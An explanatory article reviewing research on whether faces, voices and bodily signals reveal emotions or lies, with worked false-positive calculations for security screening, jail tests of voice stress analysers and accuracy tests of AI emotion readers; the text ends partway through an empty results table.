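In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel and film their faces. Trained coders then code the video using the Facial Action Coding System, which divides visible movement into numbered units. The predicted face for anger combines lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Coders record only the movements, so identifying a movement stays separate from inferring an emotion from it.

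For adults in cities, Barrett and colleagues rely mainly on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate experiments) by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. It covers 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted facial expression in 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 percent.

Popular accounts give two figures for how often people scowl when angry. Both come from Barrett, and both fall within the range in the review. She told the Association for Psychological Science in 2019 that people scowl when angry "approximately 25% of the time". Her later Scientific American essay, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives a figure of about 35 percent, but that also counts people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

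The rate depends heavily on whether partial expressions count. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) repeated the exercise for all six emotions and found an average rate of 13 percent for complete expressions and 23 percent with partial ones included.

A film clip in a laboratory may not make anyone very angry, and stronger feelings might show more clearly on the face. Two field studies of judo winners described in the review partly test this, since people who have just won a fight are presumably very happy. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, which psychologists have long treated as the mark of real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

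People make the predicted faces when researchers ask them to pose emotions. When students in several countries were asked to show how they would look if insulted, they produced the predicted anger face with moderate to strong reliability. These poses reflect what people believe an angry face looks like, and that belief may come from cartoons as much as from experience.

The review's results for the production of expressions look like this:

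| People studied | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| City adults, spontaneous faces in the laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
| City adults, spontaneous faces in everyday settings | Weak | Unknown |
| City adults, posed faces | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small-scale societies, spontaneous faces | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adults in small-scale societies, posed faces | Weak to strong | Unknown |
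| Infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People born blind | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

The "unknown" in the last column matters most for screening. Most studies did not report how often people made the expression without feeling the emotion, so the false positive rate for adults is unknown.

Infants are useful to study because they cannot yet hide or fake an expression. In one experiment, researchers gently restrained one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. The face for anger appeared in 24 percent of the infants, the face for surprise in 54 percent and the face for joy in 25 percent. When a masked stranger approached, 13 percent made the face for fear and 37 percent the face for joy.

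The fear face appeared in 13 percent of infants facing the stranger, the frightening situation, and in 19 percent of those with a restrained arm, the annoying one. Its likelihood ratio as evidence of the frightening situation is therefore about 0.7, which means that seeing a fear face makes that situation slightly less likely. The difference is nine babies out of about 150 and could be due to chance. The researchers also assumed that the stranger frightened the babies and the restraint annoyed them, but some babies may have found the mask funny.

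Videographers who filmed families at home for four days recorded older children scowling in about 16 percent of the situations that coders classed as anger, and raising their voices in 42 percent.

People born blind cannot have learned expressions by watching others, yet a review of 21 studies found that their spontaneous facial expressions during emotion resemble those of sighted people. This fits the idea that some of this behaviour is innate. But blind people can also learn about expressions from conversation, and both groups made the six predicted faces with weak reliability at best. When asked to pose, sighted people produced the standard faces for negative emotions more consistently than blind people did, as one would expect if those poses are partly a convention learned by sight.

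### The dispute over culture

The best test of universality would be to film people in remote societies during real emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured faces this way. The closest work was Ekman's with the Fore of Papua New Guinea. He asked them to show how their faces would look in various stories, then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73 percent of the happy poses and 51 percent of the angry ones, but for only 18 percent of the fearful ones, which is about what guessing would produce.

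Most other evidence concerns how people interpret faces. Penn State's *Chapter 9*, from a psychology textbook, reports a 1989 study in which 87 percent of American and 70 percent of Japanese participants correctly identified anger across eight photographs. In a later study, researchers asked Spaniards and Trobriand Islanders, who live off Papua New Guinea, to pick the angry face. Ninety-one percent of the Spaniards and 7 percent of the Trobrianders chose the scowl. The Trobrianders more often chose the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners associate with fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that also found little evidence that emotion recognition is universal.

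Part of the disagreement comes from method. Participants who must choose from a short list of emotion words cannot answer "concentrating" or "in pain", so the list produces some of the agreement. In small-scale societies, studies since 2008 have found weak to moderate agreement when participants chose from a list, and no support for the common view when they answered in their own words.

Even perfect agreement among observers would not show that a face reveals what a person feels. They could all call a man's scowl angry when he is only trying to read a departures board. The cultural results also suggest a practical problem for border screening, since a sensitivity or false positive rate measured on American students may not apply to travellers from other countries.

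### What professional actors did

Laboratory studies often ask volunteers to act out a single sentence, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", which invites a stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) instead used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed scenarios without naming an emotion. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into the biker's gleaming Harley.

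To determine which emotion each scenario called for, the researchers had 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the photographs and rate each one for 13 emotions. Anger was the most common result, with 128 scenarios, while awe had only two. Three trained coders then recorded the facial movements by hand, because they found that software systematically miscoded some of them.

To compare two faces, the team doubled the number of movements the faces had in common and divided by the sum of the movements in each face. If one actor makes four movements, another makes six, and they share two, the score is (2 × 2) / (4 + 6), or 0.4. A score of 1 means the poses are identical.

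The actors' expressions reached even moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. Anger fell short, although under the common view actors playing different angry scenes should all have made the same predicted scowl. When a computer analysis grouped the scenarios without using the 13 labels, only two reliable clusters resembled standard expressions, one the fear face and the other a mixture of fear and surprise. Another cluster, of similar smiles, came from scenes that raters had classed as happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

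Le Mau and colleagues also argue that many of their new clusters were more consistent than the traditional emotions. This claim is less convincing, because small groups selected for similarity will look consistent whichever theory is true. The researchers chose the grouping that gave the highest match scores, and ten of the twelve most consistent clusters contained only two to four photographs.

Actors are also an imperfect stand-in for passengers. Their job is to make feelings easy to read, which should have favored the common view that faces show what people feel, but good actors may also avoid clichéd expressions. Nobody knows what the actors felt, so the study measures how people portray emotion.

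In the final part of the study, 842 people rated the faces alone and another 845 rated each face together with its scenario. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, ratings of the faces alone did not reliably match ratings of the same faces in context, or the emotion the scenario called for. Observers relied mostly on the scenario to interpret the face. A guard reviewing a flagged traveller also has context, because the guard knows the software flagged that person, which is another reason to doubt that the review is independent of the software.

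### How much a scowl says about anger

The likelihood ratio of a scowl is the share of angry people who scowl divided by the share of other people who do. Barrett estimates that about 25 percent of angry people scowl. The studies seldom report the share of other people who scowl, so it has to be assumed. In the next table, 1 person in 100 is angry.

| Share of people who scowl without being angry | Likelihood ratio | Share of scowlers who are angry |
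|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 20% |
| 4% | 6.25 | 6% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 25% | 1 | 1% |

The published correlations help to narrow this down. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted face. Imagine an experiment in which half the participants are angry, a share *s* of the angry ones scowl and a share *q* of the others do. The correlation between scowling and being angry is then

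correlation = (*s* − *q*) / (2 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)))

where *m* is the share of all participants who scowl, the average of *s* and *q*. With *s* at 25 percent, a correlation of 0.30 requires *q* to be about 4 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. With *s* at 35 percent, the figure that includes partial scowls, *q* comes out at about 10 percent and the ratio falls to 3.5. Counting partial scowls works like lowering a threshold.

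This estimate is rough because the 0.30 averages six emotions and describes intensities, whereas the formula requires a yes or no. It probably also overstates how informative a scowl is, because laboratories have few of the other things that make people scowl, such as bright sun, a stomach ache or small print. A ratio of 6 is still real evidence.

Scowling is far too weak a sign of anger to use for screening. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are angry, 25 of the angry people would scowl, and so would 396 of the others. A perfect scowl detector would therefore be wrong about anger in 94 percent of its flags and would miss three-quarters of the angry people. The absence of a scowl would lower the chance that someone is angry only from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. For half the flags to be right, no more than one in 400 people who are not angry could be scowling when the camera records them.

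Better cameras cannot fix this, because the calculation already assumes that the software detects scowls without error. A developer would have to find another sign of anger or add information about the situation.

### The case for a link

Supporters of basic-emotion theory interpret the same meta-analysis as support for their view. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, point out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology. They also object to the exclusion of some studies, such as those that compared the same person's face at different moments, and believe that a fuller set of studies would show a stronger link.

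Both sides are right about the numbers but mean different things by "reliably". Witkower and colleagues mean that a link appears consistently when researchers pool many studies. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether the expected expression usually accompanies the emotion, and it does so in only 13 to 23 percent of cases. Their question is the relevant one for a screening system, although the pooled link matters for a theory of emotion. The objection about exclusions could still matter in practice, because a system with a record of a driver's usual face might do better than one that compares him with strangers. A checkpoint would usually lack that record, since most people pass through it only once.

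These studies mainly use self-report as ground truth. In an early experiment that also did so, Erika Rosenberg and Ekman (1994) had participants watch emotional films and report their feelings moment by moment, and their faces and reports tended to agree. People can misjudge or misreport their feelings, which would make the link between faces and emotion look weaker than it is. Barrett and colleagues counter that findings of such agreement have generally failed to replicate across studies in everyday settings.

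The largest study of faces in everyday life used no self-reports. Alan Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to more than six million internet videos to look for links between facial expressions and social contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions. They found that sixteen expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2020, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*). This is good evidence against the idea that faces are arbitrary local customs, and it comes from real behaviour on a scale no laboratory could match.

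But the study used context as a proxy for emotion. Wedding guests may be happy, bored or jealous, and many smile for the camera. In an essay for Scientific American, Barrett adds that the people who labelled the training videos could choose only emotion words such as "angry", not descriptions such as "scowling", and that nobody could check what the people in the videos felt. The results show that similar situations tend to go with similar faces, but not how often a particular expression correctly indicates what a particular person feels.

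*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a later experiment, analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one reported emotional experience from another. This is stronger evidence of a link between expression and feeling than the internet videos provide, and it suggests that six categories are too few. A screener would still need to know how often each pattern appears in people who do not have the corresponding feeling.

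Ekman and Keltner also replied to one of Barrett's newspaper articles, accusing her of undermining the science on universality in how people interpret faces. Their defence relies on agreement between observers, which does not establish whether the observers are right. Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues were more conciliatory in an article published alongside the 2019 review. They accepted that faces need not match six emotions one to one, and proposed measuring the head, body and voice as well.

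More recently, Van Heijst (2025) has argued that basic-emotion theories and the theory of constructed emotion address different questions and can complement each other. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a book review on an internet forum, similarly finds less direct disagreement than the two psychologists suppose. Both may well be right, but reconciling the theories would not provide the missing false positive rate.

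### From crowds to strangers, and from anger to intent

An example shows why Barrett considers emotion-reading cameras safer for measuring crowds than for judging individuals. Suppose two crowds have 10,000 people each, and 10 percent of the first crowd and 1 percent of the second are angry. Suppose also that 25 percent of angry people and 4 percent of others scowl. A camera would count about 610 scowls in the first crowd and 421 in the second. That gap is much too large to be chance, so an analyst could correctly say which crowd was angrier. But a guard who stopped all 610 scowlers in the first crowd would stop 360 people who were not angry.

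Security screening must also infer intent from anger. Suppose 1 traveller in 100,000 plans an attack, and half of all attackers are angry when they reach the checkpoint, compared with 1 percent of other travellers. These invented figures are probably generous. If a machine detected anger perfectly, about 1 in 2,000 of the people it flagged would be an attacker, which is 50 times the rate among all travellers. If it could detect only scowls, about 1 in 29,000 would be. Either machine would usually miss the half of attackers who arrived calm. Barrett also notes in her essay that people can smile in hatred while plotting an enemy's downfall.

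## Controlled studies of voice and bodily signals

Microphones and bodily sensors are appealing because they pick up changes that people find hard to fake. Few travellers can slow a racing heart at will, even if they can keep a straight face. These signals carry real information, but they mostly show how worked up a person is and reveal little about the reason.

### What the sensors measure

Voice software analyzes the pitch, loudness and tempo of speech, along with voice qualities such as breathiness and roughness. Bodily sensors record heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises when sweat helps the skin carry electricity. Many also record heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats.

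The autonomic nervous system, which runs the organs without conscious effort, controls most of these bodily signals. It prepares the body for exertion, and a person about to run needs more oxygen whether they are fleeing a dog or greeting a friend. Psychologists call this general activation arousal. Arousal also affects breathing and the throat muscles, so a voice can become higher, louder and faster in rage, panic or delight.

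*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links skin conductance and pupil size to arousal, but heart rate to whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden University, doubts that heart rate can show even whether an emotion is pleasant. He said in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *New study finds smartwatches aren’t that good at measuring stress* that it also goes up with joy and sexual arousal.

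Fear of missing a flight and fear of being caught can therefore produce the same sensor readings. Suppose every attacker is highly aroused at the checkpoint, and so are 5 percent of other travellers, because they are late, afraid of flying or upset after a family argument. Even a perfect arousal detector would then have a likelihood ratio of only 20 for identifying attackers. With one attacker per 100,000 travellers, as in the earlier anger example, about one in 5,000 flagged travellers would be an attacker.

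### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

Several signals together might separate fear from anger even if no single signal can. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this by pooling 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. Researchers in those studies provoked emotions, for example with films or imagined scenes, and measured how the body changed from a resting baseline. Barrett was one of the two senior authors, and the results favour her theory of constructed emotion.

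The table shows some of the average changes, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average).

| Emotion provoked | Brief jumps in skin conductance | Heart rate | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 0.48 | 0.07 | Too few studies |
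| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.21 | −0.09 |

Siegel and colleagues found no average bodily change that was specific to one emotion. Skin conductance changed about as much in happiness as in anger. Breathing sped up most in anger, but it also sped up in fear, and both of these averages come from only five or six studies with widely differing results.

Siegel and colleagues also found a great deal of variation within each emotion. There were enough studies to assess 35 combinations of an emotion and a signal, and 22 showed a reliable average change. In 16 of the 35, real differences between studies accounted for at least 30 percent of the variation in results. (These counts come from the paper's results section, and its abstract gives somewhat different percentages.) How the emotion was provoked explained little of this variation. The researchers think the body prepares for an action, and people do different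 things when they feel the same emotion. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each makes different demands on the heart and lungs.

The team then trained software to identify the emotion from the whole pattern of signals. It sorted 241 cases, each the average result for a group of people, into six categories. It got 31.5 percent right, which is better than picking a category at random but only slightly better than always answering "anger", which would have scored 31.1 percent because 75 of the cases were anger.

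The software recognised anger best. It correctly labelled 46 of the 75 anger cases and wrongly labelled 43 of the other 166 cases as anger, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Fear matters more at an airport, but the software recognised only 4 of the 37 fear cases and labelled 11 of the other 33 as anger.

More than half the measurements in this test were missing because few laboratories record every signal, so the researchers had to estimate them. A single experiment that records every signal from the same people might find clearer patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that certain bodily states clustered in some emotion trials more than in others. However, the participants were healthy older adults, and they all watched the clips in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. Defenders of distinct patterns also argue that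 laboratory emotions are too weak to produce them. They may be right, but researchers can't calculate a false positive rate until they find those patterns.

### Acted speech and real speech

Much research on vocal emotion uses actors, who might read a neutral sentence as if furious or terrified. The recordings are clean but, like the photographs of actors described earlier, they show only how people portray emotion. Listeners recognise acted emotions well above chance. They can also recognise strong emotion in spontaneous speech, but the milder and more mixed feelings of ordinary conversation are harder to hear. A frightened traveller may also be trying to hide the fear.

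Research on lying has the same weakness, because a volunteer who lies at an experimenter's request has nothing to lose. According to Damphousse in *Voice Stress Analysis*, some supporters of voice lie detectors argue that laboratory failures do not count against the products because such lies cause no stress. The objection is fair, and it is why his team tested two of the products in a jail.

### How voice stress analysis is supposed to work

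The older of the two products is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which went on sale in 1988. By 2006 its maker claimed that more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used it. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) describes the theory behind it. Muscles tremble very slightly, and the stress of lying is supposed to change this "microtremor" in the muscles that produce the voice. The software charts each answer, and the examiner reads a pointed peak as truth and a flattened one as deception. For comparison, the examiner also tells the person to lie about something harmless, such as whether they have ever broken the speed limit.

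In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, the Swedish phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) checked the research that sellers cite for this theory. That research dealt with muscles that move the body, such as those in the arms, legs and fingers, and did not mention lying. They found only one experiment that looked for the tremor in the larynx. Its researchers put wire electrodes into one young man's throat muscles and detected no tremor at around 10 cycles a second, although the same method detected it in his biceps.

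One man is a very small sample, and Eriksson and Lacerda accept that the larynx might tremble at some other frequency. But a single cycle of a 10-per-second tremor lasts longer than most speech sounds, so a short "no" leaves little tremor to measure. Eriksson and Lacerda also cite a test in which engineers fed a similar analyser artificial tones with varying amounts of tremor, and its stress reading hardly changed.

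The second product, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), comes from the Israeli company Nemesysco. Eriksson and Lacerda found about 500 lines of simple code in the patent, although the product's promoters spoke of 8,000 mathematical algorithms. The program converts the sound into a series of numerical samples and counts "thorns", where one sample is higher or lower than both its neighbours, and "plateaus", where neighbouring samples are nearly equal. It compares these counts with a calibration recording of the same speaker and turns the differences into labels such as stress or untruthfulness.

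The counts depend partly on how the equipment digitises the sound, and the patent gives no reason why more thorns should mean more emotional stress. Eriksson and Lacerda called the ideas behind LVA "complete nonsense", and Nemesysco disputed their article. The two critics had simulated the program from its patent without running the commercial version. A method with a bad theory can still work by luck, so finding out whether LVA works requires a test with good ground truth.

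### The jail test

Damphousse's team interviewed 319 men within a day of their arrival at the Oklahoma County jail. They asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP (a hallucinogen) in the past 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample. Both companies had trained the researchers and approved the questions, so the products had a reasonable chance to succeed.

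Averaged over the five drugs, the software flagged 15.0 percent of deceptive answers and 8.5 percent of truthful ones.

| Drug | Deceptive answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 7.8% | 11.7% | 0.7 |
| Cocaine | 17.8% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| Opiates | 20.0% | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| PCP | 22.2% | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Methamphetamine | 7.1% | 11.2% | 0.6 |
| Average | 15.0% | 8.5% | 1.8 |

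The average likelihood ratio of 1.8, which would make a flag at least weak evidence of a lie, depends on the results for opiates and PCP, which very few of the men had taken. For marijuana and methamphetamine, truthful answers were flagged more often than lies. The overall difference was statistically significant only for PCP, and Damphousse and colleagues warn against relying on that result because so few men lied about PCP. They concluded that the programs did no better than chance.

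Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) initially did better than the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA). LVA caught 21 percent of lies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of truthful answers, while CVSA caught 8 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent. LVA lost this advantage when the vendors' own experts interpreted the output. The LVA experts caught 4 percent of lies (3 of 68) and wrongly flagged 7 percent of truthful answers (45 of 668). The CVSA expert could not judge about half the recordings, and in the rest flagged 19 percent of lies and 27 percent of truthful answers. If the charts contained useful information about lying, more expertise should have improved the results.

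Urine tests provide much better ground truth than an actor's script, but they are imperfect. A heavy user who last took cocaine four days earlier might test positive while truthfully denying recent use. Such errors could hide a small effect, but they could hardly make a good lie detector miss 85 percent of lies.

Even if these rates are accurate, the software would be far too inaccurate for mass screening. If 100 people in a population of one million were lying about something dangerous, it would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag about 85,000 others.

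### Where a figure like 97 percent comes from

Many users were still satisfied. Eriksson and Lacerda quote a police investigator who compared his test results with suspects' confessions and put his success rate at about 97 percent over three years. CVSA's maker advertised cases in which suspects confessed after seeing their charts.

A coin could produce an even better record. If half of 200 suspects are guilty, a coin might flag 50 guilty people and 50 innocent ones. Detectives interrogate only the people it flagged, and 40 of the guilty confess. All 40 confessions agree with the coin, so its success rate is 100 percent. This calculation leaves out the 50 innocent people it flagged and the 50 guilty people it cleared. A confession is also poor evidence that a flag was correct when the flag helped to produce it, and Damphousse mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used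 the software.

People may also lie less when they believe a machine will catch them, as students did with the fake lie detector described earlier. In the jail study, 14 percent of men who had used drugs denied it, compared with 40 percent in an earlier survey at the same jail that used no voice software. The men were different and the earlier questionnaire was longer, so the software may not explain the whole gap. But this effect could save money for insurers, or for the British councils that later tried voice software on benefit claimants, even if the software detected no lies.

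### Wearables in daily life

Watches and rings have an advantage over voice analysers because they can record a person for weeks. Wrist sensors predict mood and stress well in the laboratory, but *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that they do worse in everyday use, where people move about, take the device off and react to things that no experimenter controls.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues had 781 students wear a Garmin watch for three months and regularly report how they felt. For most students, the watch's stress readings had a very weak association with their own reports or none at all, according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). The watch may have correctly measured arousal in students who were excited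 or climbing stairs, but an employer using it to find distressed staff would still be misled. Garmin's processing may not help much, since plain heart rate was more closely related to felt stress than the company's stress score was in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025).

Published accuracy figures are often much higher than these results suggest, partly because of how researchers split their data. Two consecutive minutes of one person's heartbeat are nearly identical. If one minute goes into the training data and the next into the test data, software can score well by recognising the person. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* cites a model with more than 98 percent accuracy whose performance fell sharply once researchers kept each person's data in one set or the other. *A Narrative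 Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection* reports that researchers still widely test software on the people it learned from.

A stricter test is to train the software on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) used this test on three datasets, one on stress and exercise, one on exams, and one on mental workload. Average accuracy was 71, 63 and 50 percent respectively, well below the results from ordinary train-test splits, and it varied widely from person to person.

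Average accuracy can also be high even when the software fails for some people. In *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025), a general model worked well for most participants but was less than 64 percent accurate for 3 of the 21. One method in the paper was 89 percent accurate with either all the sensors or the motion sensors alone, and 83 percent accurate with the bodily signals alone. The software may have learned how people moved during each task more than how stressed they were.

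Developers are making progress on detecting stress in people whose data was not used to train the software. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) describes a method that removes person-specific differences from the signals. It beat earlier methods on both laboratory and everyday data. In *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, a study of 127 people, software distinguished mental stress from ordinary activities and also worked on kinds of stress missing from its training data. This helps avoid flagging a passenger who has just run for a plane, but not one who is worried about missing it.

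### What personal calibration adds

Software can do better if it compares each person's readings with what is normal for that person. In an invented example with bell-shaped distributions, average heart rates differ between people with a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, each person's own rate varies with a standard deviation of 5, and fear adds 10 beats. Software that uses only the population average has to detect those 10 extra beats against a combined standard deviation of about 11 (√(10² + 5²)). With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of calm people, it flags 23 percent of frightened ones. Using each person's own average reduces the standard deviation to 5, and the same threshold rule then flags 64 percent of frightened people. The likelihood ratio rises from about 4.5 to 13.

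Real studies also find a benefit from fitting a separate model to each person. In *Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data*, Kargarandehkordi, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) followed 20 adults with high blood pressure for about four weeks and compared personal models with one model trained on everybody. On the accuracy index used in the polygraph example, where 0.5 is guessing, the personal models averaged 0.849 at predicting high stress and the shared model 0.641. The shared model did better for 3 of the 16 people whose data were usable.

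The personal score is probably too high, because the researchers chose each person's best model using the same data they scored it on. The shared model benefited from training on earlier data from every participant, which a checkpoint would not have. Personal models can also bring only small gains. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* followed 39 students wearing Oura rings. Personal models predicted the coming week's attacks slightly better than chance, and a general model did no better than chance.

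Calibration need not always take weeks. *Beyond EDA*, a 2026 review, cites work in which a few samples from a new user significantly improved a general model. A haulage firm could collect such samples from its drivers. An airport could try asking each traveller some neutral questions first, but travellers in a queue may already be anxious. An attacker who was nervous from the start would have a high baseline, so later readings would look normal.

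To calibrate the system properly for a crowd, the authorities would have to identify everyone in it and keep records of their bodily signals from calmer days. They would also need labelled examples of the target state, and travellers would not report each time they felt hostile intent. Kargarandehkordi's participants supplied an average of 185 stress reports each, and four of the 20 still had too few high-stress moments for the analysis.

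## Accuracy tests of AI emotion readers and lie detectors

Developers of emotion readers and lie detectors usually advertise a single accuracy figure. That figure depends on the software, but also on who labelled the test recordings, whose faces and voices were in them, and how common the target state was. Two products with 90 percent accuracy may therefore have very different false positive rates when used at a border.

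### How developers build and score a system

To test an emotion reader or lie detector, researchers first download photographs, cut clips from podcasts or television shows, or film volunteers. People then label each recording, for example as "angry" or "deceptive". The developers set some of the recordings aside and train the software on the rest. During training, the software predicts a label for each recording, and a training program adjusts the software's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the label people chose. After many rounds, the developers run the software on the recordings they set aside (the held-out test). The accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. Testers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini often skip the training and ask the model what emotion a clip shows.

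Accuracy can hide poor performance on rare emotions, so many researchers also report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each emotion into one number between 0 and 1. The "macro" F1 averages these scores with equal weight. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three leading face-reading models on collections of internet photographs. On one collection, ExpW, the best model was 73 percent accurate but had a macro F1 of only 0.50. Most of the photographs show happy or neutral faces, which the models recognise well. Anger, disgust and fear, the emotions a security screener would care about, are the rarest labels in ExpW, and a model trained on it did worst on those three.

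Some testers avoid this problem by using equal numbers of every emotion, but that creates another one. A 2025 competition in recognising emotion from podcast speech had a test set of 3,200 clips spread evenly over eight emotions, according to *MATER* (2025), an entrant's paper. The organisers' baseline system had a macro F1 of about 33 percent, and the best result reported in *ABHINAYA* (2025) was 44 percent. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers had also left out clips whose emotion the labellers could not agree on, although a system listening in a station would have to deal with such speech too.

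Suppose a system detects half of the fearful clips in such a test and wrongly flags 7 percent of the others. Of the 3,200 clips, 400 are fearful, so the system makes 200 correct flags and 196 false ones, and about half of its flags are right. If only one clip in 100 were fearful, as might happen in a real crowd, the same system would make 16 correct flags and about 222 false ones, and about 7 percent of its flags would be right.

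### Whose judgement the labels record

Labellers usually see or hear only the recording, so they can report what a person appears to feel but not what the person feels. The field's own definitions reflect this limit. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of facial expression recognition as identifying observable expressions.

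AI is now very good at rating emotions in portraits as experts do. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven freely available models that process both images and text. It used 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.553, and it was above 0.468 for all eleven models.

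But the portraits came from image generators, so a model could get a perfect score without detecting any real emotion. The human standard was also low, since agreement among the experts was only 0.20 across all 40 emotions.

To test whether software can detect what people feel, researchers have to ask those people what they felt. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled, then tested the models on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The scores below measure agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

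| What the model predicts | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| How excited the speaker is (model using sound) | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| How positive the speaker feels (model using the transcript) | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The model that used sound predicted human observers' ratings of a speaker's excitement fairly well, but it was almost useless at predicting the speaker's own rating. The observers' ratings did not agree with the speakers' own ratings either (−0.04), and software trained to imitate observers will reproduce their mistakes. Part of the gap may come from the method, since each speaker gave one rating for about two minutes of speech and may have remembered some moments better than others.

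The result for positive and negative feeling is more encouraging. When people talked about something that mattered a great deal to them, a language model's estimates agreed with their own ratings at 0.8, but agreement was close to zero when the subject mattered little. The same model also judged how much each subject mattered, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. This is a problem for checkpoints, where most travellers answer routine questions about luggage and dates of birth.

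In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model used video of people working with a robot to describe their emotions. Its descriptions were closer in meaning to those of human observers (similarity score 0.860) than to what the participants said they had felt (0.693).

### Posed faces and unfamiliar photographs

Many of the "real-world" photographs used to train emotion readers show people performing for a camera. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, sampled two of the most popular collections and judged 46.5 percent of the AffectNet images and 35.3 percent of the RAF-DB images to be posed. They had to devise their own criteria, such as a plain studio background or a recognisable film actor, and they sampled every emotion equally, so the shares in the full collections may differ. Even so, a system trained on these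 photographs has learned partly from expressions that people made deliberately to convey an emotion.

Acted speech is easier for software too. El-Tawil and colleagues also tested their sound model on recordings of actors. Its agreement with the speakers' own ratings of excitement was 0.53 for the actors, compared with 0.03 for the unscripted monologues. The actors had rated themselves while watching their recordings, much as an observer would, so acting may explain only part of the difference.

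Some systems do well on spontaneous facial expressions. *Contrastive Language-Image Learning with Augmented Textual Prompts for 3D/4D FER* (2025) reports 92.58 percent accuracy on three-dimensional video of 41 people reacting naturally in a laboratory, and 86.07 percent when the system had trained on a different dataset. But the cross-dataset test used only two of the laboratory tasks, which *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) identifies as the ones for happiness and disgust. Random guessing would get about half of those right, and telling happiness from disgust is much easier than telling fear from surprise.

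A harder test is to train on one collection of photographs and test on another with the full set of emotions. Jamróz and colleagues did this for all three of their models. The accuracy of the best one was:

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
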